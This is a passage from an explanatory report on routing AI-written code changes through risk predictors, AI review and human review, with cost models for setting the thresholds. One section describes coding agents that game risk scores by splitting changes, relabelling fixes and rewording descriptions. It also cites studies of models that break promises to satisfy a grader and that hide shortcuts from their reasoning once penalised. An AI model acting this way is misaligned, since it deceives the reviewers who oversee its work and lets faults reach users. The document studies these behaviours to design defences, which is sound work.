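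This helps explain why PyTorch limits GreenLight to maintainers with approval rights over the files they are changing. A maintainer could have approved the same change if a colleague had submitted it. The AI therefore replaces a second trusted reviewer, and the maintainer who submits the change is still supposed to read the code. PyTorch says the aim is to speed up pull requests that are already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging. If maintainers began submitting agents' work without reading it, the AI would be the only reviewer, even though the rule on who may submit had not changed.

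Requiring someone to sign off doesn't guarantee that they read the code. Before Vercel's experiment, every pull request in the repository needed human approval, yet more than half received no comments and reviewers approved 18% within five minutes. Some of those reviewers may have read a simple change and found nothing wrong. At Ona, lead times fell because engineers now merge soon after the AI approves, and Stark doesn't report how many look at the code again before merging.

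PyTorch is considering an exception for AI-written code that nobody has read. It might accept such code if a program checks the code's output and a person has reviewed that program. The engineer signing off would then approve a short checker instead of thousands of generated lines. This could work for a sorting routine, where it is easy to check that the output is in order. It would be harder for the retry loop, because someone would first have to specify how many attempts it should make and when it should give up. As of May 2026, PyTorch had not yet merged any code this way.

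## Theory and training experiments: whether agents would learn to look low-risk

Companies' written rules for approving changes automatically are easy to guess. A change should be small, avoid code that handles payments or passwords, and have a clear description. A coding agent that learned these rules might write safer changes, or write the same changes and make them look safer. No published study seems to have tested this by training an agent against a change-level defect predictor. The available evidence is theory about how people respond to scores, and experiments that trained models against other kinds of automated judge.

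### Scores that change what they measure

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a Jury, which sets a rule for accepting or rejecting, and a Contestant, who knows something about the rule and can pay to change their own features. The Jury wants to classify contestants by the features they started with. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) gives the usual formula for the contestant's choice. A contestant with features *x* picks the new features *x′* that maximise

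γ *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

where *f*(*x′*) is 1 if the rule accepts *x′* and 0 if not, γ is what acceptance is worth, and *c* is the cost of moving from *x* to *x′*. Contestants therefore fake their features only when faking costs less than acceptance is worth.

If automatic landing saves an engineer 20 minutes but splitting a change into harmless-looking pieces takes 30, the engineer won't bother splitting it. A coding agent can split the change in seconds, so almost any benefit makes splitting worthwhile.

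Hardt and colleagues look for rules that stay accurate after contestants have responded to them. One way is to set a stricter threshold than would otherwise be necessary, so that only contestants who started close to it can reach it. This works if faking takes more effort the further a contestant has to move. If faking takes almost no effort, a risky change can reach any threshold that a safe one can, and a stricter threshold mostly keeps out authors who don't fake.

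In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proposed a broader theory called performative prediction, for cases where acting on a model's predictions changes its later data. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises the theory's central idea, performative stability, as a point where predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them. A risk score can change the data even if nobody games it. For example, flagged changes may get more careful review and then cause fewer incidents, so the prediction looks wrong because the review it prompted prevented the incidents. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies such cases, where the prediction itself alters the outcome.

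Unlike ordinary drift, this shift happens because people use the score, so retraining the predictor can set off another one.

### Gaming and real improvement

Responding to a score can improve the quality it is meant to measure. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) studies which kinds of effort a scoring rule encourages. In its model, a person divides effort between activities. Some, like studying, raise that quality, while others, like copying homework, raise only the score. A rule can't encourage an activity if another mix of activities produces the same measured features with less effort.

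The same distinction applies to the features that risk predictors use.

| What the predictor uses | Lowers the score but not the risk | Lowers both |
|---|---|---|
| Lines and files changed, and how widely they spread | Splitting one task into several changes | Leaving out edits that the task doesn't need |
| Whether the change fixes a defect | Calling a fix a cleanup | Nothing |
| Title, message and test plan | Reassuring wording | Running the tests in the plan and fixing what they expose |
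| Nesting, number of methods, style violations | Moving nested code into small helper functions | Simplifying the logic |
| History of the files | Putting the fix in a quieter file where it doesn't belong | Little that one change can do |
| Author's experience | Submitting through an account with a long record | Nothing quick |
| Results of tests that someone else wrote | Writing special cases for the tests' inputs | Fixing the fault |

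Size is the most important example because so many predictors rely on it. *Cluster-guided LLM-Based Anonymization of Software Analytics Data* (2025) gives the usual reason for using it, that large or complex commits are statistically more likely to introduce bugs. But an agent can make its changes smaller by splitting them, which takes less effort than finding a simpler solution. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition, putting more weight on size would then encourage splitting rather than simplification.

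Small changes are easier to review and to undo, but if the pieces land automatically, only the second benefit remains.

Suppose a logistic regression calculates the log-odds of a defect as −6.2, plus 0.02 for each modified line, 0.4 for each file, and 0.7 if the change fixes a defect. The retry loop, a fix with 60 lines in three files, gets −6.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.7 = −3.1, which is a probability of 4.3%. The agent then submits the same code as four changes of 15 lines, each in one file and each described as a cleanup. Every piece gets −6.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = −5.5, or 0.4%. If 4.3% of such tasks really contain a fault, and splitting doesn't remove it, 1,000 tasks turn out like this:

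| | One change per task | Four changes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Risk score of each change | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Changes sent to a reviewer, with a threshold of 1% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Tasks with a fault | 43 | 43 |
| Faulty changes as a share of all changes | 4.3% | 1.1% |

Nobody now reads the 43 faulty tasks before they land. A team that tracks defects per change would see its defect rate fall by three quarters, even though its users would encounter as many faults as before. Meta's first trial of extra reviewers had a related weakness, because one of its main outcomes was a drop in the risk score itself.

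Retraining would correct the score for a while. The new predictor would learn that such small changes are faulty 1.1% of the time, and with the same threshold all 4,000 would go to reviewers. Similar small changes from authors who had never split anything would go to reviewers too. The agent could then lower its scores again by splitting its changes into even smaller pieces.

### How an agent could acquire the habit

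An agent could learn to game defect prediction without understanding it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so developers who train an agent this way could teach it to game the prediction just by rewarding approval.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, already trains its autocomplete model on whether users accept its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. A model trained with a more complicated version of this reward made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model and had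 a 28% higher acceptance rate.

That was the intended result, but rewarding agents for landing changes could also have unintended results. Suppose people approve 85% of the changes they review, while every change below the risk threshold lands automatically. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for each landed change then gains 0.15 on average by getting a change below the threshold. Training would strengthen whatever behavior lowered the risk score, even if nobody deliberately included the score in the reward.

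Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned something similar from its users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. The post also mentions that models can learn to split code into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity metric, though it gives no measurements. This would be an easy way to mislead a predictor that relies on code structure, like Prime Video's.

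Cursor argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated training environment, because they complain when the work isn't done. But users can only complain about problems they notice, and many defects take months to surface, while Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour.

Approval is also an imprecise measure of good work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand and found that 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit reviewer involvement. A reward for merging could give the agent credit for the reviewer's work.

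An agent that sees its risk score could game it without any training. If an organisation tells the agent to get a change below the threshold, the agent can keep revising the change until the score is low enough. In the earlier example, each trivial revision had a 10% chance of clearing the warning, so making 20 revisions instead of three would raise the agent's chance of success from 27% to 88%. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that repeatedly improved their code against a public score while researchers tracked a private one. The gap between the two scores widened as the agents took more steps, and asking the agents to reflect on their work didn't consistently help.

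People can also make agents look low-risk through their choice of which prompts to keep. Suppose a team tries two versions of a runbook, the second with instructions to work in small steps and describe each one simply. With the first, 40% of changes land automatically, and with the second, 70% do. If both produce faults in 4% of tasks, the team will probably keep the second because it saves more time. After several rounds, the remaining prompts would be ones that lead to low risk scores, though neither the agent nor the team had tried to deceive anyone. The same could happen when a company picks a coding model by how often its changes land.

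### Experiments that reward clean code

The experiments closest to defect prediction reward a model when an automated tool finds nothing wrong with its code. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector the researchers built to find security holes, such as user input that reaches a database without a safety check. In early experiments, the model received a reward of 1 if the detector found nothing and 0 otherwise. It learned to write empty code or only comments.

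Yao and colleagues fixed this by adding unit tests. The new reward was α times the detector's result plus (1 − α) times the share of tests passed, with a reward of −1 for code that couldn't run. With α at one half, clean code earns 0.5 if it fails every test and 1 if it passes them all. The resulting models usually did better than other methods at writing code that was both clean and correct.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) is even closer to defect prediction, because its reward comes from a trained model instead of fixed rules. The researchers anticipated that empty code would always count as safe. They therefore penalised code whose length differed greatly from what the code-writing model had produced before training, and gave the full security reward only to code that kept a similar structure.

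*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of methods for improving AI-written code, cites a study in which penalties from code analysis tools alone pushed small models towards shorter code. Short code would get a low risk score from any predictor that relies on size. If researchers measured improvement with the same tool they used in training, they couldn't tell whether the model had learned to write better code or only to avoid the tool's penalties.

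*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* avoided that problem. The 2025 experiment trained one model with a reward for code quality and another without it. Experts who didn't know which model had written which answer preferred the code from the model rewarded for quality, and that code was correct at least as often. Rewarding a quality score can therefore really improve code, at least when the score reflects what experts value and correctness also counts.

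A change-level risk score may be easier to game than Yao and colleagues' detector, which traces what the code does. Many risk predictors depend on size and history instead, and some code models seem to rely on surface cues. Requiring changes to pass tests would stop an agent from submitting empty code, but not from splitting a working change into smaller ones or describing it misleadingly.

### Models that side with their grader

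Two experiments from 2026 studied more general versions of the problem. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards good behaviour, so the researchers gave models false beliefs that put them in conflict:

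1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared their styles. If both copies follow the grader, they write in opposite styles.

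The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They chose features with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

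The next experiment tested honesty. A model promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. This table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so testing only under those conditions would have suggested that training had improved it.

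These results make it more plausible that an agent would respond to a risk score once it believed the score affected its reward. But o3 is an old model, and released versions have also had safety training. The increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed on realistic programming exercises, the task set most like ordinary agent work. Writing single quotation marks is also much easier than disguising a faulty change.

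Google's evidence comes from a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. The training process had access to the model's written reasoning, so mentioning a shortcut could reduce the model's reward. The numbers are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

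An organisation that penalised high risk scores could similarly end up with fewer warning signs but just as many faults. The comparison works best for titles, messages and test plans, because an agent can reword them as freely as its reasoning. It works less well for code, which is harder to disguise because it also has to work.

Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Google tested a defect predictor. Researchers could test one by training two copies of a coding agent on the same tasks, rewarding both for passing tests and the second also for getting low risk scores. They would then compare the copies on hidden tests. If the second copy had lower risk scores but failed as many hidden tests, it would have learned to game the predictor. If it also failed fewer hidden tests, at least part of the drop in its risk scores would reflect a real reduction in defects.

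### Keeping the score away from the agent

The simplest precaution is to leave the risk score out of the agent's training. Google's comparison run supports this, since the model kept mentioning shortcuts when the training process had no access to its reasoning. But a developer who rewards the agent for landing changes would also have to exclude those that landed automatically, or the score would still influence the reward. It would be better to base the reward on hidden tests.

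Most organisations don't train their own agents, so they can't enforce this. A vendor's model learns from many customers whose risk scores differ, so it is unlikely to learn the quirks of any one predictor. It could still learn what most predictors have in common, such as giving lower risk scores to small, tidy changes with confidently worded descriptions.

Organisations can more easily hide the score from the agent, which would at least stop it from revising a change until the score drops. But the agent would still have an incentive to look low-risk. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people who can't see a classifier will still try to get a better result from it. An agent, or the people who write its prompts, can learn from which changes get merged and from public research on defect prediction. Secrecy also hurts honest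 authors, who can't fix a problem if they don't know why the system flagged their change.

### Making gaming harder

An organisation could rely more on features that are hard to fake. An agent can easily reword a message, but it can't easily fake the results of tests that someone else wrote and that it can't see or edit. It also can't hide which service the code runs in or what data the code can reach. If an AI reviewer's verdict is one of the features, it needs protection too. Gozel (2026) notes in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* that systems can game the AI judges that score them.

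Dropping every feature that is easy to fake would make the predictor much less accurate. In KG-Commit's tests, the number of added lines alone achieved most of the best predictor's advantage over chance. Scoring the whole task is a better way to handle splitting. In the retry loop example, the four pieces together come to 60 lines in three files. Even if the agent still calls the work a cleanup, the log-odds are −3.8 and the risk score is 2.2%, so the task goes to a reviewer. Comparing the description with the original bug report would show that the work was a fix and return the risk score to 4.3%.

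Authors could still submit the work in small pieces, which would keep the benefits for reviewers. To decide how much oversight each piece receives, the system would need to compare the whole task's score with the threshold.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as one task. If a person starts the agent with a prompt or a ticket, the system can group every change that follows from it. But agents like Meta's RACER can create their own tasks, so an agent could split the work before any ticket exists. The system would then have to group changes by the files they touch, the code they depend on and when they arrived. This would sometimes combine unrelated work and miss pieces of the same task submitted weeks apart.

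### Reading a random sample

The most reliable check is to have people read a random sample of agents' tasks, whatever their risk scores. An agent can't lower its chance of selection by changing its work, because the sample is random.

The sample shows whether falling scores reflect falling risk. Suppose reviewers find half the faults in the work they read. Before the agent in the example learned to split its changes, they would have found about 11 faults in a sample of 500 tasks. Afterwards, the four scores for each task add up to only 1.6%. If the risk had really fallen that far, reviewers would find about four faults in a new sample of 500. If they find 11 again, the agent's work probably only looks safer, since at a true risk of 1.6% they would find 11 or more in only about one in 300 samples.

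Reviewers should read each sampled task as a whole, because a fault that depends on two pieces may not be visible in either one alone. They also shouldn't see the risk score. The comparison works only if reviewers stay about equally good at finding faults, so the organisation could occasionally plant known faults to check this. An agent trained to win approval might learn to write faults that reviewers tend to miss. Running extra tests on the sampled tasks and recording their later incidents would catch some of these faults.

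Sampling could also discourage gaming. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate their assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant who gets caught ends up 2 worse off than one who gets the loan. If the lender detects 5% of false reports, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, lying costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same at 20% detection, or at 5% detection if getting caught costs the applicant 8 instead of 2.

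Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that whether people can game a feature depends on both the feature and how the institution checks it. An organisation that checks enough changes could therefore keep using their size and descriptions in its risk score. They also warn against checking as much as possible, because audits sometimes accuse honest people.

The theory assumes that people know the audit rate and want to avoid the penalty. A coding agent has no money to lose, so the penalty would have to be a lower reward in training or a lost privilege, such as automatic landing for its runbook. Losing a privilege affects future changes only if someone then rewrites the prompt or replaces the agent. Even for people, it can be computationally intractable to determine whether any audit policy would make honesty the best choice. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*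 (2020) proves that this is true even with only two people to audit.

Using the sample as a training penalty could also make it less useful as a measurement. Google's model learned to stop mentioning shortcuts when mentioning them was penalised. Similarly, an agent penalised for faults that reviewers find could learn to produce faults they miss. The organisation would then see fewer faults in its sample without knowing whether there were fewer in production. It would be safer to keep at least part of the sample out of training and use it only to decide whether the risk score still works and which agents may land changes automatically.

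## What routing costs and where to set the thresholds

How much checking a change deserves depends on its risk score, how much damage an incident would do, how much time and money each check takes, and how often the check works.

### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that a change would cause an incident if it landed unchecked, and *L* the loss if it did. An oversight tier costs *c* per change and stops a share *d* of the harmful ones. Sending a change to that tier has an expected cost of

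*c* + *pL*(1 − *d*)

which is the price of the check plus the expected loss from harm that gets past it. The best tier is the one with the lowest total. A stricter tier B is cheaper overall than a looser tier A when

*p* > (*c*<sub>B</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>) / (*L*(*d*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>))

so the threshold is the added cost divided by the loss times the added detection.

As an illustration, suppose an incident costs $50,000. These are the expected costs per change at three levels of risk:

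| Tier | Cost of the check | Harmful changes caught | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | 0% | $50 | $500 | $2,500 |
| AI review | $1 | 30% | **$36** | $351 | $1,751 |
| Human review | $60 | 50% | $85 | **$310** | $1,310 |
| Expert review with extra tests | $300 | 70% | $315 | $450 | **$1,050** |

Moving from AI review to human review costs $59 more and catches another 20% of harmful changes, so it pays when *p* is above 59 / (50,000 × 0.2), or about 0.6%. Moving from human review to expert review pays when *p* is above 240 / (50,000 × 0.2), or 2.4%. AI review is cheap enough here to be worth using on any change with more than a 1 in 15,000 chance of causing an incident.

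If human reviewers caught only 35% of harmful changes, the organisation would have no use for ordinary human review. Human review would beat AI review only when the predicted risk was above 2.4%, but expert review would already beat AI review above 1.5%.

The rule assumes that the change will land. At *p* = 1%, even the best tier leaves an expected cost of $310. If an agent's cleanup change is worth less than that, the organisation should reject it, even if it cost little to write.

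### Why most flagged changes are harmless

Suppose 50 of 10,000 changes would cause incidents, and the predictor catches 60% of those 50 by flagging 10% of all changes, the level Meta gives as an example for its own score. Reviewers then read 1,000 changes, of which 30 are harmful, so precision is 3%. If they find the fault in half of the harmful changes, they prevent 15 incidents, or about one for every 67 reviews.

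The 67 reviews needed to prevent one incident are worthwhile because they cost about $4,000, while an incident costs $50,000. But reviewers who almost never find anything may stop looking carefully. If their detection rate fell to 10%, preventing an incident would take 333 reviews and cost $20,000, and the $1 AI review would catch three times as many faults as they do.

The 9,000 unflagged changes contain the other 20 harmful ones. Having people review all 9,000 would prevent ten incidents at a cost of $54,000 per incident prevented, slightly more than an incident would cost.

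| Policy for 10,000 changes | Cost of checking | Incidents | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | 50 | $2.50 million |
| People review everything | $600,000 | 25 | $1.85 million |
| People review the flagged 10%, the rest land unchecked | $60,000 | 35 | $1.81 million |
| AI reviews everything | $10,000 | 35 | $1.76 million |
| People review the flagged 10%, AI reviews the rest | $69,000 | 29 | $1.52 million |
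| Experts review the flagged 10%, AI reviews the rest | $309,000 | 23 | $1.46 million |

The last policy lets through fewer incidents than having people review everything, and its checking costs about half as much. Without a risk score, the cheapest policy would be AI review for everything, so the score saves about $300,000, or $30 per change. Sending a random 10% of changes to experts instead would cost $1.96 million in total.

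The 3% is an average, though, and flagged changes near the cut-off may be well below 2.4%. If so, the organisation should send only the riskier flagged changes to experts.

### Cost models of defect prediction

The figures of 67 and 900 reviews per prevented incident are also the limits that a published cost model would give for this example. Herbold (2019), in *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction*, adds up the cost of checking what a predictor flags, the loss from defects it misses, the loss from defects that reviewers then fail to find, and the cost of setting up and running the predictor. If that last cost is negligible, flagging some changes beats both checking nothing and checking everything when

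flagged / (harmful flagged × *d*) < *L*/*c* < unflagged / (harmful unflagged × *d*)

In the example, the limits for human review are 67 and 900. An incident costs 833 times as much as a review, just under the upper limit, so flagging 10% is only slightly cheaper than reviewing everything. If an incident cost $60,000, the ratio would be 1,000 and reviewing everything would be cheaper. Some policies in the table do better than both options because they use AI review, which this comparison leaves out.

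Herbold also simulated predictors on files from 15 Apache projects. In most projects, a predictor with high recall could save money even with a precision below 25%, and no project required high precision. The simulated errors were random, while real predictors tend to make errors on particular kinds of code.

The model also allows for defects that span several files. If reviewers have a 50% chance of finding the problem in each of two files and must find it in both, their chance of catching the defect falls to 25%. The same could happen when an agent splits a task and different people review the pieces.

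Real predictors did less well. *Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential* (Tunkel and Herbold, 2021) compared 20 accuracy measures with possible savings and found no stable relationship. Even the best model could save money in only 63% of cases. This is probably because a few very large files account for most of the cost of checking, while ordinary accuracy measures count every file equally. The models predicted defects in whole files at each release, so the 63% may not apply to individual changes, but agents' changes also vary greatly in size.

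Research on change-level prediction usually accounts for inspection effort by assuming that reviewers can inspect only 20% of the modified lines, as Kamei and colleagues did. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) traces the figure to a finding that about 20% of the code contained most of the defects. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) acknowledges that there is "nothing magical" about it, and Niu and colleagues still used it in 2025.

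Lines are an incomplete measure of effort because a reviewer also needs time to understand the context of each item. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (2019) gives an example in which 20% of the effort, measured in lines, covers 600 of 2,000 modules and finds 10 of the 40 defective ones. Opening 30% of the modules at random would have found about 30% of the defective ones, so the result is worse than chance for the number of modules opened, even though finding 25% with 20% of the effort looks better than chance.

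The threshold rule can include both kinds of effort. If a human review costs $30 plus 50 cents per line, reviewing the 60-line retry loop costs $60, a 10-line change $35 and a 400-line change $230. Human review is then worth its cost when the predicted risk is above 0.34% for the 10-line change and above 2.3% for the 400-line one. Long changes will often exceed the higher threshold anyway, because they tend to be riskier.

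### What AI review costs and catches

Recent measurements give some idea of realistic values for AI review. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 agent-written patches to Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

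| Reviewer | Cost per review | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, low effort | $0.002 | 22% | 6% |
| Haiku, high effort | $0.008 | 49% | 11% |
| Sonnet, high effort | $0.047 | 51% | 9% |
| Opus, low effort | $0.044 | 33% | 6% |
| Opus, medium effort | $0.095 | 53% | 6% |
| Opus, high effort | $0.120 | 55% | 6% |

For Opus, going from low to medium effort cost $0.41 per extra wrong patch caught, and going from medium to high cost $2.30. These costs were low because most of the patches were wrong. If only 0.5% were wrong, the same two steps would cost about $50 and $280 per extra catch, still far less than a $50,000 incident.

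False alarms can cost more than the reviews themselves. If an engineer spends $30 worth of time on each correct patch that the AI rejects, the total cost per review is about $1.80 for Opus at high effort and about $3.40 for Haiku at high effort, even though Haiku has the lower price.

Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the settings is a strong gate, since each accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

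AI reviewers did worse in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 174 real pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, though 78% of its comments were useful. The models were older. The projects had also merged these pull requests, so human reviewers had presumably missed most of the defects, and the one-third figure may be closer to what AI can add to human review than to what it would catch alone.

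Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI reviewers assist people rather than decide what merges. Under the threshold rule, though, even a weak reviewer can be good enough to approve a change if the expected loss, *pL*, is small. For a change with an expected loss of $50, a reviewer that catches only a third of faults is the best choice, because a $60 human review would cost more than it saved even if it caught every fault.

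AI review can also be much more expensive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service that sends a team of agents to each pull request, takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25. People still decide whether to approve the change. At $20 and a detection rate of 30%, AI review would pay for itself only on changes with a predicted risk above 0.13%, though a deeper review presumably catches more.

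If AI review catches 55% of harmful changes and human review catches 50%, human review makes sense only as an addition to AI review. If their errors are independent, the two together catch 77.5%, and adding human review is worth its cost when a change has more than a 0.53% chance of being harmful. If human review adds only five percentage points to the catch rate, that threshold rises to 2.4%.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human review is no longer worth the time it takes, which the paper puts at 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations. That could be true for low-risk changes but not for high-risk ones. To find the risk level above which human review is worth the time, an organisation would have to measure how many faults its own reviewers find after the AI has finished.

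### Percentile thresholds and calibrated probabilities

The rule needs a probability, but organisations like Meta set thresholds by rank. A backtest can link ranks to probabilities. The second column below comes from the 2023 test of Meta's best model. People had normally reviewed those changes, so the third column estimates how many were harmful when submitted, assuming reviewers had caught half of the harmful ones.

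| Changes ranked by risk | Caused an incident after review | Harmful when submitted | If every change became twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 0.88% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Next 5% | 0.54% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Next 40% | 0.19% | 0.39% | 0.78% |
| Safest 50% | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.16% |

With the thresholds of 0.6% and 2.4%, human review is worthwhile on average for the riskiest 10% of changes as submitted. A P90 threshold, which lets the other 90% skip human review, would therefore be about right.

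If a new coding model makes every change twice as risky, the ranking stays the same, so the P90 threshold still sends 10% of changes to human review. But human review is now worthwhile for the riskiest half, and expert review for the riskiest 5%. A threshold based on predicted probability would move those changes to stricter tiers, as long as the predictions had doubled too.

A predictor is calibrated when its probabilities match the real rates, so that about 2% of the changes it gives a 2% risk turn out to be harmful. Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, tested three predictors on data from Qt and OpenStack. They grouped changes with similar predictions and measured the average gap between the predicted and observed rates, which ranged from 2 to 35 percentage points.

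They then tried Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression from a predictor's raw outputs to known outcomes in separate data. It reduced the gap to between 2 and 4 points for two predictors and made little difference for the third. Even 2 points is more than three times the 0.6% threshold. In those projects, 8% to 13% of changes were defective, and the error could be smaller where harm is rarer. But a small average gap isn't enough, because a predictor that gave every change the average probability would have almost no gap and still be useless for routing.

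Some miscalibration is easy to correct. Meta trained its language model on one harmful change for every five harmless ones. If the real ratio is one to 499, the odds of harm in the training data are about 100 times too high. Dividing a score's odds by 100 turns a score of 0.5 into a probability of about 1%, and 0.2 into 0.25%. In the illustration, the change scored 0.5 would go to a person and the one scored 0.2 to AI review.

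A risk predictor doesn't stay calibrated. If a new coding model writes changes that look like the previous model's but fail twice as often, the predictor gives them the same probabilities until someone recalibrates it, for example with the fault rate in a random sample of changes.

A language model can also estimate the probability of harm, but it is better not to tell the model how bad each kind of mistake would be. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI reviewers for the probability that a patch would fail its tests. One version of the prompt said that accepting a bad patch was as bad as rejecting a good one, and another said it was ten times as bad. This difference should lower the threshold for rejection from 50% to 9.1% without affecting the probability estimates, but the estimates moved by an average of 14 to 17 percentage points,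 depending on the reviewer.

Much of that movement also occurred when the researchers repeated the same prompt, but changing the costs clearly added to it for three of the four reviewers. One reviewer, Mistral, often gave the threshold itself as its probability. With the higher cost in the prompt, all four reviewers' decisions were worse than rejecting every patch.

Kudum and colleagues reduced losses for all four reviewers by asking for the probability under equal costs and applying the 9.1% threshold in code, but this still did no better than rejecting every patch. Half the patches in the test were faulty, and none of the reviewers was accurate enough to approve patches safely at that fault rate.

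### Reviewer time, delay and shared knowledge

In the example where every change became twice as risky, the share of changes that deserve human review rose from 10% to 50%. Few organisations have five times as many reviewers available. When reviewers are fully booked, a review costs more than $60 because it displaces another one.

The organisation should then rank changes by the expected loss that each hour of review prevents. If human review adds 20 percentage points of detection, reviewing a change with a 2% risk prevents an expected loss of $200, and reviewing one with a 1% risk prevents $100. If the riskier change takes two hours to review and the other takes 15 minutes, the less risky change should go first, because reviewing it prevents $400 of expected loss per hour, compared with $100 for the riskier one. A model of review effort like the one Dao and colleagues built could help estimate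 the hours, although theirs predicts comments rather than time.

A percentile threshold keeps the workload within the hours available, but it can hide a shortage of reviewers. If more changes exceed the probability threshold than people can read, the organisation could slow down its agents instead of merging the excess with less checking.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a mid-sized company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Review work rose just as much, and AI review largely replaced human review.

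*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for signs of harm after such a mandate. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled pull request than after other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The study counted any fix by the same developer in the same repository, so it could easily have missed a modest rise in defects.

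Waiting for a reviewer also has a cost. If the delay costs $40 per change, human review costs $100 in total and is worthwhile only when the predicted risk is above 1%, rather than 0.6%. The cost of delay varies widely, since waiting a day matters much more for a security patch than for a cleanup.

AI review doesn't necessarily speed up pull requests. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after a company adopted an AI review tool. The trend differed between the three projects studied, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase.

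*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial. Reviewers who saw AI-written patches for problems they had raised spent 5.5% longer looking at the change, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. Showing the patches only to code authors and collapsing them for reviewers avoided the increase. The cost of an AI tier should therefore include any human time it takes up.

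Review also spreads knowledge of the code. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, which found that this benefit mattered as much as finding defects. If reading a change saves the team $20 later, human review has a net cost of $40 and is worth that cost when the change's risk is above about 0.4%.

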